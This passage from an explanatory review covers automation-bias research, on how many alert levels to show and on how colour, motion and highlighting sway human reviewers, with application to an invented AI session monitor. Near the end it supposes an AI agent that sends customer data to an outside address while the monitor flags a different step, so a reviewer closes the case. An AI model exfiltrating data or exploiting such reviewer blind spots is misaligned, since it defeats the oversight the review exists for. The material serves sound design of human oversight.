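The result was clearer when the displayed score was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of wrong-priority error. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than displayed and around 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores and for 15% of the other investigated reports in that range. Workers were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have been mandatory, whatever score the screen displayed.

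"Wrong" in this study means different from the score that the tool would have given with correct inputs, and many of the differences were small. A worker could correct an error without noticing it, since someone who decided from the call alone would also have investigated more of the serious cases. The workers did not ignore the tool altogether, because the share of reports deserving a mandatory label that they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But nothing in the study indicates that they recognised the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have done so if the tool had displayed its inputs. Reviewers can therefore make good decisions case by case while their organisation remains unaware that its system is broken.

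The workers had several things that most laboratory participants lack. They had the information from the call and could look up the correct values in the county's records, so their evidence did not depend on the faulty inputs. They had time to examine that evidence, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They could disagree with the tool, although some disagreements needed approval. A real child's safety was also at stake.

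Access to accurate evidence can't be the whole explanation, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed the aid. However, the students had to turn away from other tasks to check the gauges, whereas assessing the report was the call worker's main task. This difference fits the attention account, but the researchers could not vary the workers' circumstances, so they could not establish which ones mattered. They ask whether staff who join after the tool is introduced, and never practise without it, would do as well.

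People can reject correct advice more often than they follow incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials in the public sample and 3.9% in the cadet sample. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, an error known as algorithm aversion. This comparison depends partly on how often the advice is right, because more accurate advice gives people more chances to reject it wrongly. The experiment tested only commission errors, so its low rates are not evidence that people would notice a missing alert.

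### How large the effect is, and who escapes it

The pooled estimate that researchers still cite comes from medicine and predates current AI systems. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in 2012 and found that wrong advice from clinical decision aids raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone were wrong 20% of the time, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. Such ratios depend heavily on how hard the task is. In Skitka's experiment, unaided students missed almost nothing, and the aid multiplied omissions about fourteenfold.

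A figure for automation bias measured in one workplace is unlikely to apply to another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. For example, an alert's appearance can affect what a reviewer notices, and so can a misplaced marker on an image.

Expertise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

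| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades, correct suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, so an organisation that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have seen no reason to prefer the experts. The drop in each row overstates the harm from incorrect suggestions, because the left-hand score includes any help from correct ones. Each group's unaided score would probably lie between the two scores in its row.

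*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that measured accuracy before and after participants saw the AI's output, found much smaller losses. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both cases. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them. The images and the form of the advice also differed from those in the mammography research, which could also explain the smaller losses.

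More experienced people may be less willing to take advice of any kind. Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's estimates, and they point out that this could also lead experts to neglect accurate advice. In signal detection terms, some of the benefit of expertise may come from a change in the criterion rather than a better ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. However, Dratsch's very experienced readers were at least as accurate as the others when the suggestions were correct.

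Warnings have a weaker effect than expertise, at least while the advice is on the screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes another experiment in which people classified samples of dark and light cells. For one type of sample, the AI always gave the wrong answer. People working without the AI misclassified 4% of those samples, compared with 35% for people who had its help and 32% for those who were also warned that it could make mistakes. A reviewer who gets a general warning still has to work out which outputs are wrong.

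The warning made more difference after the AI's help ended. People who had worked with the AI without the warning kept making its characteristic mistake on their own, misclassifying 24% of the samples it used to get wrong. Those who had received the warning misclassified 15%, and people who had never had the AI's help misclassified 6%.

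## Choosing how many alert levels to show

A likelihood alarm has more than one threshold on its score, so the reviewer can tell strong cases from marginal ones. The invented monitor's "high" and "low" labels are an example. Researchers usually count the silent or "safe" state as a level, so a binary alarm has two levels and the invented monitor has three.

### What the extra levels add

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint where an automated aid looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. Thirty of every 100 bags contained one. In its binary form, the aid labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe". Its likelihood form added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. For an aid that was right about 80% of bags, Zhou calculated these frequencies per 100 bags:

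| Message | Item present | No item | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Warning | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| Possible safe | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Safe | 2 | 40 | 5% |

The top two rows make up the binary alarm's "Danger" (24 of the 38 bags contain a forbidden item), and the bottom two make up its "Safe" (6 of 62). The aid detects forbidden items equally well in its binary and likelihood forms (d′ = 1.68), but with the likelihood form the screener knows that four of the aid's six misses are among the 20 bags labelled "Possible safe".

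This knowledge helps only if the screener acts on it. Suppose she has only the message to guide her and must either search a bag or let it pass. If an unnecessary search is as bad as a missed item, her best policy with the binary alarm is to search every "Danger" bag, which produces 20 errors. With four levels she should still search only the "Danger" bags, and she makes 18 errors, only two fewer. If a missed item is eight times as bad as an unnecessary search, she should search any bag with more than a one-in-nine chance of containing an item. That now includes the "Possible safe" bags, and her total falls from 62 to 46, counting each miss as eight errors.

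In theory, a four-level likelihood alarm can't leave an operator worse off than a two-level alarm, because she could treat the top two levels as one and the bottom two as another. If people do worse with the likelihood alarm, the cause must be how they use it.

### Experiments with graded alerts

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988 and tested one on people while they did another task. Like Zhou's, their system had two alert levels and two no-alert levels. It improved on a binary alarm only when the workload was high. The experiment had just four participants, so Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) treat it as exploratory in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*.

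A larger experiment had a similar result for workload. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) gave 30 students two flight-related tasks and a series of engine alarms. Each half-hour session had 100 alarms, 18 of them true. For each alarm, the students could carry on with their other tasks or open a screen of engine readings. In one session, all the alarms looked and sounded alike. In the other, 16 were high-likelihood alarms (88% correct) and 84 were low-likelihood alarms (5% correct), and the students knew these percentages.

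With the binary alarm, the students checked 56% of true alarms and 54% of false ones, as expected when nothing distinguishes the two. With the likelihood alarm, they checked 80% of true alarms and 27% of false ones. The gain on true alarms was larger under high workload. Some of the gain may be due to the more urgent colour, wording and pitch of the high-likelihood alarms.

These averages imply that students checked about 96% of the high-likelihood alarms and 25% of the low-likelihood ones, so about three of the four real faults behind low-likelihood alarms went unchecked. Students had an incentive to ignore low-likelihood alarms, because doing so earned more points on average than checking them. With the binary alarm, checking every time would have earned the most points on average, but students checked only about half the alarms and missed out on many points.

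Wiczorek and Manzey examined what happens when people can verify an alert. In a simulated chemical plant, 60 participants did subtractions to order supplies and decided which containers of finished product to repair. The binary alarm and the likelihood alarm each raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. Of the binary alarm's alerts, 43% were correct. The likelihood alarm divided the same alerts into 16 red alarms, 88% of which were correct, and 52 amber warnings, 29% of which were correct. Half of the participants could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

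| Type of alert | Repaired, no picture available | Repaired without opening the picture | Opened the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Likelihood, red | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Likelihood, amber | 31% | 1% | 92% |

Without the picture, people made fewer wrong decisions with the likelihood alarm. With the picture, both groups made far fewer wrong decisions, and the type of alarm no longer affected the number. The likelihood groups completed more orders with or without the picture. So when people could check, the extra level saved them time but did not make their decisions about the containers more accurate.

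In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) made the evidence harder to open and found no advantage for a likelihood alarm over a binary one, although one would expect that saving to matter more when checks take more effort.

### A fourth level or a stricter threshold

Sorkin and Zhou made their fourth level by dividing the silent side of the scale. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, researchers in Berlin, instead divided the warnings. Their 2014 paper, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared two, three and four levels with 44 students, using the chemical-plant task without the picture. The four-level system split the 52 warnings into 18 amber ones, half of which were correct, and 34 yellow ones, 18% of which were correct.

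Students with the binary alarm acted on 38 of its 68 alerts. The three-level and four-level groups both acted on all 16 red alarms. The three-level group also acted on 12 of its 52 warnings. The four-level group acted on 12 of its 18 amber warnings but only 1 of its 34 yellow ones. Wrong decisions fell with each added level because students made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between groups.

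The four-level group behaved almost as if the system had a single threshold, between amber and yellow. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) therefore built a binary alarm with its threshold at that point. They compared this stricter alarm with the lenient binary alarm and the two likelihood alarms in a study of 60 students, who again had no picture.

Users of the stricter binary alarm had the highest d′ and missed the fewest faults, even though that alarm failed to flag about seven of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about one for the other three systems. The four-level alarm gave a higher d′ than the lenient binary alarm, and the three-level alarm did not differ significantly from either.

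People missed fewer faults with the stricter alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more, because they ignored fewer of its alerts. In the 2014 experiment, students ignored 30 of the lenient alarm's 68 alerts, and about 13 of those 30 would have been real faults. The stricter alarm was right 69% of the time, and people evidently followed every alert it gave, since all of its users made identical numbers of errors. Based on the experiment's alert counts, someone relying only on the messages could expect at best about 18 wrong decisions per 100 containers with the stricter binary alarm or either likelihood alarm. People reached that figure with the stricter alarm because they only had to follow what it indicated.

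This is a strong argument for a higher threshold when reviewers can see only the alert, but it depends on conditions that many workplaces don't meet. Thirty per cent of the containers were faulty, and participants lost as many points for an unnecessary repair as for a missed fault. For the invented monitor, where harm is rare, a threshold that makes about 70% of alerts correct would miss half of the harmful sessions. Zirk and colleagues suggest four levels as a compromise. They doubt that many designers would choose an alarm that misses more events, since the designers could be held responsible for those events.

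Adding levels beyond four seems to bring little benefit. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, tested three, four and five levels with 48 people. The four- and five-level groups made a higher percentage of correct decisions than the three-level group, but did not differ significantly from each other. Zirk and colleagues also describe a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff, who found no significant differences between systems with four, six and eight levels.

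### How to state the likelihood

Reviewers also need to know what each level means. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three ways of describing a detector's reliability. The detector gave binary alerts, so the experiment did not test the number of levels.

Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred, and could switch to a set of drone photographs to look for a person, but could see only one display at a time. Each student worked with a less reliable detector and a more reliable one, and a line of text showed the detector's reliability throughout. For the less reliable detector, one group read that 74% of its outputs were correct. A second group read its predictive values: 54% of its alerts were correct, and it was correct in 92% of the cases where it gave no alert. The third group read that it flagged 87% of threats and gave no alert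 in 69% of the cases without a threat.

The descriptions had a large effect on reliance, measured as the share of silences that people accepted without looking at the photographs:

| What the text gave | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% |
| Overall share correct | 47% | 80% |
| Detection rates for threats and non-threats | 38% | 60% |

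The groups did not differ significantly in compliance with alerts or accuracy in finding threats. But people who read the detection rates controlled the circle worse and earned lower total scores than either other group, apparently because they looked at the photographs too often. People who read the predictive values did not earn significantly higher total scores than those who read the overall share correct.

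Du and colleagues treat the negative predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so if 92% of silences are correct, people should accept 92% of them. This has the same flaw as probability matching, because people can't tell which silences are wrong. The total scores are better evidence for showing people predictive values than how closely their reliance matched those values.

Detection rates are hard to use because the reviewer has to combine them with the base rate, which the students did not know. Someone who reads that the invented monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions may conclude that an alert is 90% likely to be correct, when the true figure is 8%. A note on the monitor's "low" alerts, such as "about 1 in 30 of these is correct", directly gives the reviewer the chance that such an alert is correct. Du and colleagues note that people reason more accurately with counts than with percentages,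 although their experiment used only percentages.

### A likelihood alarm that did worse than the aid alone

Zhou tested the checkpoint aid at three reliability levels, 70%, 80% and 90%, with only six graduate students at each. The students knew how reliable their aid was and had nine seconds to judge each image. Each student judged 100 images with the binary alarm and 100 with the likelihood alarm. They also used a third mode, which hid the "Safe" bags, but Zhou left it out of the d′ comparison.

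When the aid was 70% or 80% reliable, d′ did not differ significantly between the two alarms. With the binary alarm, people did better than the aid alone by about 70% when it was 70% reliable, about 41% at 80% and about 11% at 90%. With the likelihood alarm at 90% reliability, their average d′ was 1.87, which was below the aid's own 2.56 and significantly lower than the same six people achieved with the binary alarm.

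Zhou suggests that the intermediate messages caused confusion and added little information at 90% reliability. These messages can hardly explain the whole loss, because only 16 of every 100 bags received one. A person who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message would have to misjudge about 13 of those 16 bags for d′ to fall to 1.87. More likely, people also overruled some of the aid's confident messages. The extra levels might have encouraged this by drawing attention to the aid's uncertainty, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

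With six people per group, one or two individuals could also have strongly affected the result. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one of the three exclusions. That student's accuracy was below the aid's, which Zhou took as a sign that he had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Yet average performance with the likelihood alarm at 90% reliability was also below the aid's. The apparent decline in d′ with the likelihood alarm between 80% and 90% reliability comes from comparing different people and was not statistically significant.

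Response times did not differ significantly. Students working with the 70% aid wanted more information even if it slowed them down. They also tended to rate the likelihood alarm highest, but the differences in their ratings were not significant. Zhou recommends a likelihood alarm for less reliable aids and a binary alarm for highly reliable ones. The experiment gives some support for using a binary alarm with highly reliable aids, but it does not show that the likelihood alarm improved detection at any reliability level.

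### Why the results conflict

The experiments gave people different amounts of other work. A likelihood alarm can save attention by showing which alerts need a check, but that is useful only if people have something else to do. Zhou's students had no second task, so they could not have shown this benefit. Sorkin and colleagues and Bustamante and Bliss found the clearest gains under high workload. The saving also depends on how people respond to the binary alarm. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found no improvement in the ordering task, and they point out that their binary group had acted on fewer alerts than the binary group in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, so there was less time to save.

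The effect of an extra alert level also depends on whether people can see the underlying evidence. In the chemical plant, the extra level improved decisions when people had only the alert. When they could open a conclusive picture, the extra level changed which alerts they checked. Reviewers whose evidence is informative but inconclusive, such as an X-ray image, have a harder task than in either of those cases because they have to combine the evidence with the alert level.

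An alert's level may represent something other than likelihood. Wickens and Colcombe found no gain from a third level in their cockpit experiment, but Wiczorek and Manzey question whether that system was a likelihood alarm, because its levels indicated the distance between aircraft.

People also simplify the levels. They often treat the top one as certain, although 12% of the red alarms in the chemical plant were false. Even though they could check the picture, participants repaired 63% of the containers with red alarms without looking at it. Of the 14 people who used Zirk and colleagues' four-level alarm, 10 ignored nearly all of its lowest-level warnings, 18% of which were correct. This made sense under the experiment's scoring, but anyone who ignored the invented monitor's "low" alerts would miss 6 of the 18 harmful sessions it flags each day. Calling the bottom level "Safe" encourages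 people to make the same mistake, since 5% of the "Safe" bags in Zhou's table contained a forbidden item.

### Two, three or four levels

Two levels are enough if reviewers have only one possible response and no evidence except the alert. In that situation, Zirk and colleagues' results support using a strict threshold, provided the organisation can tolerate the extra misses. Two levels may also be better when the system is more accurate than its reviewers, though the evidence comes mainly from Zhou's study of six students.

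Three levels are easiest to justify when reviewers are busy and can check the evidence. They can act at once on the highest alerts, check the middle ones and leave the silent cases alone. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants largely worked this way and got more done. But the highest alerts must be accurate enough to act on without a check. The invented monitor's "high" alerts are correct only 37.5% of the time, so its reviewers should still check every alert and use the label only to decide which to open first.

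A fourth alert level is worth adding only if people respond to it differently from the other three. In the Berlin experiments, it helped people separate the warnings worth acting on from those they could ignore. A company that must check every warning would gain less from that, but it could use a fourth level to give some warnings a longer deadline. Suppose it split the monitor's 186 "low" alerts into one group to read within the hour and another to read by the next day. The split would be useful if reviewers kept to both deadlines. If they read everything within the hour anyway, the company could merge the two groups. If they never opened the second group, the fourth level would have caused them to miss any errors those alerts flagged.

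## Choosing colour, motion and highlighting

After choosing the number of alert levels, a designer decides how each one should look. Most guidance starts from urgency mapping, the rule that a signal should seem as urgent as the case it marks. For example, the American conflict alert has a faster pulse, which sounds more urgent. If the system ranks a case wrongly, the same colours and movements draw reviewers' attention to the wrong place. They may also make reviewers more confident that the system is right.

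### From urgency to colours and flash rates

The US rule for alerts in airliner cockpits, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), ranks alerts by how soon the crew must notice them and how soon it must respond.

| Level | Crew must be aware | Crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not necessarily at once | Possibly, later | Any except red or green |

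Warnings and cautions must also reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Garmin's *System Alert Messages*, a manual for a commercial flight display, lists red, amber and white as the colours for the three alert levels.

The rule also limits the use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck for anything other than alerts. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Updating Flight Crew Alerting Standards* (2009), the FAA proposed this limit to reduce the errors that occur when those colours have other uses. If red could mean a fire, a route line or a negative number, pilots would have to work out each time whether they needed to act. FAA (2013) later advised designers to keep the position, wording, colours and sounds of alerts consistent.

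The cockpit rule sets no flash rates, but the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, does. A high-priority light is red and flashes 1.4 to 2.8 times a second. A medium-priority light is yellow and flashes 0.4 to 0.8 times a second, and a low-priority light is cyan or yellow and stays on. Control rooms in refineries and power stations often use flashing instead to show that nobody has acknowledged an alarm yet. A steady red light there may mark an emergency that an operator is already handling, so people who move between these workplaces need to learn what flashing means in each.

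Colour can also fail because bright daylight in a control tower makes screens harder to read, and some touch screens look washed out from an angle. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) therefore suggest in *Signal Design Handbook* that each level also have its own shape, such as a red square for the highest priority and a yellow triangle for the next. This would also help reviewers who cannot tell red from green.

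A more basic difficulty with urgency mapping is that the system can only estimate how urgent a case is. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report that controllers often consider a low-altitude warning more urgent than a conflict alert. Yet low-altitude warnings are more often unnecessary. The controllers' ranking may still be sensible, because there is very little time to act when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. But a red mark based on that ranking shows how urgent the case would be if the alert were correct, not how likely the alert is to be correct. A designer can use colour for urgency and state the likelihood in a short note, like the one suggested for the invented monitor's "low" alerts.

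To deal with wrong alerts, the cockpit rule requires designers to prevent unnecessary alerts as far as they can, and to give the crew a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert if the alerting system itself has failed. The crew must not be able to do this by accident or out of habit, and the display must show clearly that the alert is suppressed.

### Where people look first

In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) use the SEEV model, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, which explains where people look in terms of four factors. Salience is how much something stands out. Effort is the work of looking at it, such as moving the eyes or head a long way. Expectancy is how often a person has learned to expect new information in that place, and value is how much it matters to see that information. In a simple version with equal weights:

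attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

The air traffic controller from the opening example has a wrong red alert about two airliners on curved approaches and a correct grey alert about a light aircraft. She has learned that alerts on these approaches seldom need action and that light aircraft often change course, so her expectancy is lower for the red alert. A collision would be equally bad in either case. The grey alert is further down the screen, so it takes slightly more effort to reach.

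| | Red alert (wrong) | Grey alert (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 9 | 2 |
| Effort | 1 | 3 |
| Expectancy | 2 | 6 |
| Value | 8 | 8 |
| Attraction | 18 | 13 |

If both alerts were grey, the first would score only 11 and the controller would probably look at the second one first. Her experience would lead her to the right aircraft, but the red draws her attention to the other one. With these invented numbers, any salience above 4 would have the same effect.

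Looking at the wrong alert first does little harm if the controller can dismiss it in a few seconds. It becomes dangerous if she starts calling the two airliners, because she has only about a minute to deal with the light aircraft.

Eisma and colleagues tested the role of salience with 33 students, who watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. In half of the trials, the screen hid every dial except the one the student was looking at. Students divided their attention less effectively in those trials, although they still looked more often at the dials with faster pointers. When all the dials were visible, they had evidently used both movement at the edge of their vision and what they had learned about each dial to decide where to look next. Movement was a reliable guide in this task because the faster pointers crossed their lines more often. An incorrect red mark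 attracts attention in a similar way, but to a place where nothing is wrong.

### Colour, blinking and movement

Colour does not always attract attention, especially when the reviewer is looking at another part of a large screen. In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) had 30 air traffic specialists, five of them controllers, guide an aircraft along a route while acknowledging notifications about other aircraft. The notifications appeared well away from the guided aircraft, and each person received eight of each design:

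| Design | Missed, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Static orange-red text | 20 |
| Coloured text that blinked (800 milliseconds on, 200 off) | 21 |
| Coloured text inside four yellow chevrons that pulsed outwards | 0 |
| Circles that closed in on the aircraft from the one being guided | 0 |
| A darkened screen on which the aircraft stayed bright and shook | 0 |

People were also about three seconds slower, on average, to respond to the two text designs. French air traffic control already used static text for lower-level warnings and blinking text for urgent conflict alerts. The two did not differ significantly in how well they attracted attention, so the display failed at urgency mapping even though its designers had nominally followed the rule.

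The two most conspicuous designs, the darkening screen and the circles, led people to make more errors in guiding their own aircraft. The chevrons attracted attention without measurably worsening performance on that task. Imbert and colleagues recommend the chevrons as the best compromise and would keep the other two designs for extreme emergencies such as an imminent crash.

Movement may not account for the chevrons' whole advantage, because they also covered a larger area than the blinking text and were yellow, which people see better than red at the edge of their vision. The experimenters also told participants to put the notifications first, so controllers with other priorities might miss more. Every notification was genuine, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a conspicuous alert that is wrong.

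The timing of a signal matters as well as its form. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe an experiment by Loft, Smith and Bhaskara in which people had to remember to treat certain aircraft differently while looking for conflicts. A flash reduced their memory errors when it appeared with those aircraft, but a reminder that did not point out the aircraft as they arrived made no difference.

### When red changes the judgement

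A mark can also affect what reviewers conclude after looking, because they may treat it as evidence that the system is right. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, studied this with 214 university teachers. All had grading experience, but only 16 had used software that detects AI-written text or checks for AI plagiarism.

Every teacher graded the same Chinese course paper on online education, which the researchers had written to be of medium quality. Before reading it, the teachers saw a report from a fictitious detector, AcademicCheck, that gave the paper's "AI content" as either 7% or 87%. About half of the teachers at each percentage saw four of the paper's sentences in red, and the rest saw them in black. These sentences were conventional phrases with no obvious errors.

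| Mean rating | 7%, no red | 7%, red | 87%, no red | 87%, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0–100) | 73.3 | 71.9 | 60.6 | 51.6 |
| Overall quality (1–10) | 6.83 | 6.50 | 5.02 | 4.26 |
| Language (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.19 | 4.05 | 2.89 |
| Logical structure (1–7) | 4.49 | 4.37 | 3.53 | 2.89 |
| Likelihood that AI wrote it or helped (1–7) | 2.23 | 2.92 | 5.93 | 6.35 |
| Readiness to intervene (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.72 | 4.89 | 5.66 |

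The percentage had the largest effect. Without any red, the average score was 12.7 points lower when the report showed 87% than when it showed 7%. Red lowered the score by a further 9.0 points at 87%, but by only 1.4 points at 7%, which was not significant. Readiness to intervene, by asking for a revision, reminding the student of the rules or requesting an explanation, followed a similar pattern.

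Du, Liu and Xian suggest that the percentage made teachers suspicious and the red sentences then gave them what looked like proof. The ratings for language fit this account, because red lowered them even when the report said 7%, and the highlighted phrases used wording that a suspicious reader might find mechanical. However, red did not raise the teachers' belief that AI was involved any more at 87% than at 7%, though at 87% that belief was already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. The teachers also answered all the questions at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell whether suspicion lowered the scores or a poor impression of the paper increased suspicion.

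It is less certain that red has a stronger effect when the percentage is high, because the difference was clear for the score out of 100 but not statistically significant for the overall rating out of 10. The red versions also came with matching text, which presented the highlighted passages as needing review and varied with the percentage, so some of the apparent effect of colour may come from the wording. This weakens the researchers' recommendation that reports use more neutral phrases such as "manual review recommended". The teachers who saw red had already read wording of roughly that kind, and the experiment can't show that it was harmless.

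The experiment measured teachers' judgement, not whether they noticed the detector's errors. No teacher had to decide whether the detector was right, and the researchers did not compare correct reports with wrong ones. A teacher who gave a lower mark because they believed the 87% figure may have been using the available information reasonably. The lower ratings for logical structure are harder to defend, since an argument is equally clear whoever wrote it. But the ratings for originality, language and structure were so closely correlated that they may all reflect one general impression.

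These effect sizes are also specific to the experiment. Du, Liu and Xian chose two extreme percentages, used a single paper and gave the teachers no information about the student. A teacher who knows the student's earlier work and sees a figure of 40% would probably respond less strongly.

### An arrow to the wrong object

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) varied both the type of cue and whether it was correct. Their 56 psychology students wore headsets that overlay images on the real world and searched a room for one object among 48, all built from coloured toy blocks and deliberately hard to tell apart. In each trial, the headset first showed the target for five seconds, then the student searched with one of three cues or without help. A green arrow kept pointing to the target as the student turned. A small map marked the target's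 position with a yellow box. An icon kept a picture of the target in view but did not show where it was.

Half of the students had cues that were always correct. For the other half, about one cue in six was wrong. When a cue was wrong, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow or map led to a similar object in its place. The correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present". The experimenters had warned these students that the cues might be unreliable.

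| | Accuracy when the cue was correct | Accuracy when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

Students without a cue were right about 65% of the time, so a correct cue of either kind helped them considerably. The arrow also made searches about 10 seconds faster, but the icon made them slower than they were with no cue. When the arrow or the map was wrong, students nearly always accepted the wrong object. Warden and colleagues give an error rate of about 92% for these two cues, although the 13% accuracy they report for the arrow implies an error rate of 87%.

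The wrong arrow affected students' judgement as well as their attention. They had to compare the object it pointed to with the target they had seen, and they either skipped this comparison or got it wrong. They took longer to respond when the arrow was wrong, which suggests that some had doubts but chose the object anyway.

The difference between the arrow and the icon should not be attributed entirely to how compelling the arrow was, because students with the icon could still see the target's picture when they chose, while students with the arrow had to remember it. An arrow combined with a picture might have kept most of the speed and prevented some of the errors. Some errors would also have occurred without any cue, because the objects were so similar. Warden and colleagues allow for this by using the unaided error rate over all trials, about 30%. Even so, difficulty alone does not explain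 most of the errors with the arrow and the map.

### How one cue can hide another target

A wrong cue can do harm even when the reviewer correctly rejects it. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied this with professional screeners at an international airport. The analysis covers 99 screeners, out of 115 according to the paper's highlights or 112 according to its abstract.

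The screeners had up to 15 seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag contained a bomb, a gun or a knife. A simulated explosives detector drew red frames around 48 of the 64 bombs. It also wrongly framed 32 harmless items, and the screeners were in three groups that saw these wrong frames on different bags. In the first group, they were all on bags with nothing prohibited inside. In the second, they were all miscues, meaning that the bag also contained a gun or knife outside the frame. The third group had 16 wrong frames of each kind.

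Both groups that had miscues missed more knives than the group without them, and Huegli and colleagues reported a difference of about 8% between groups. For guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, the second group did not differ significantly from the first, though the third group did worse than the first. All three groups found between 90% and 93% of the bombs.

The screeners accepted far fewer of the wrong frames than of the correct ones, so they were not simply following the frames. They could recognise that a frame was wrong and still miss the knife. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may cause people to stop searching the bag. Screeners who have just looked for a bomb's wires and power source may also be less prepared to recognise a blade, because in research on repeated searches, people make more errors when the second target looks different from the first. Average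 response times did not differ between the groups, which counts against the idea that screeners stopped early, unless time spent on the frame replaced time they would have spent on the rest of the bag. The researchers did not record eye movements, which could have settled the question.

The loss per miscue may be larger than the average of 8%, because only half of the bags with knives in the second group had a miscue. If the cue had no effect on the other half, the loss on the miscued bags would be about twice the average. The third group had half as many miscues but did no better with knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that this is because every wrong frame in the second group meant that there was a gun or knife somewhere else, so screeners could learn to keep looking. In the third group, a wrong frame often meant that there was nothing to find. Real checkpoints are more like the third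 group. Prohibited items are also far rarer there than in this experiment, where 24% of bags had one, and the researchers expect miscues to do more harm when targets are rare.

Every screener in this experiment had the detector, so the experiment can't show how much the correct frames helped. Huegli and colleagues cite a study by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which students looked for knives in X-ray images. Correct cues helped the students, but when the cue pointed to the wrong place, they missed most of the knives. In the airport study, the detector was designed to find explosives, so its frames weren't meant to help with knives, but they still affected how well screeners found them.

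In attentional tunnelling, the more general pattern, people concentrate on one part of a task and neglect others that matter as much or more. Warden and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which soldiers looked for enemy targets using a cue that was right 85% of the time. Some saw the cue on a handheld display and others as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped more when it was correct and did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. It also made soldiers less likely to notice high-priority threats that had no cue.

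More recent evidence for tunnelling is weaker. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments in which people looked for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected, higher-priority target, which was never cued. People followed wrong cues, and did so slightly more often when two cues pointed to the same wrong object. But the tendency to miss the high-priority target was only a trend.

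An alert queue can cause the same problem within a single case. Suppose an AI monitor highlights a deleted file in a session record, and the reviewer finds that the deletion was harmless. If the agent also sent customer data to an outside address, but the monitor didn't highlight that step, the reviewer may close the case before reading that far. The log would record that she correctly rejected a false alert.

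### How strong to make a mark

To measure how the strength of a mark affects error detection, an experiment has to show people both correct and wrong cues, in both weak and strong forms. These experiments differ in how close they come to that:

| Experiment | What differed between the cues | Whether cues were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imbert and colleagues | Colour, blinking and movement | Always |
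| Du, Liu and Xian | Red with matching text | Not tested |
| Huegli and colleagues | Where the wrong frames appeared | Varied |
| Yeh and Wickens | Handheld display or headset arrow | Varied |
| Warden and colleagues (2023) | Arrow, map or icon | Varied |

None of the five experiments measured how much more often reviewers accept a false alert when it is red or flashing than when it is plain. Du, Liu and Xian's results make such an effect plausible but don't give its size. Yeh and Wickens and the 2023 study by Warden and colleagues come closest to measuring it, but they compared ways of pointing to a location. Both found that the cue that helped most when it was right also did the most harm when it was wrong.

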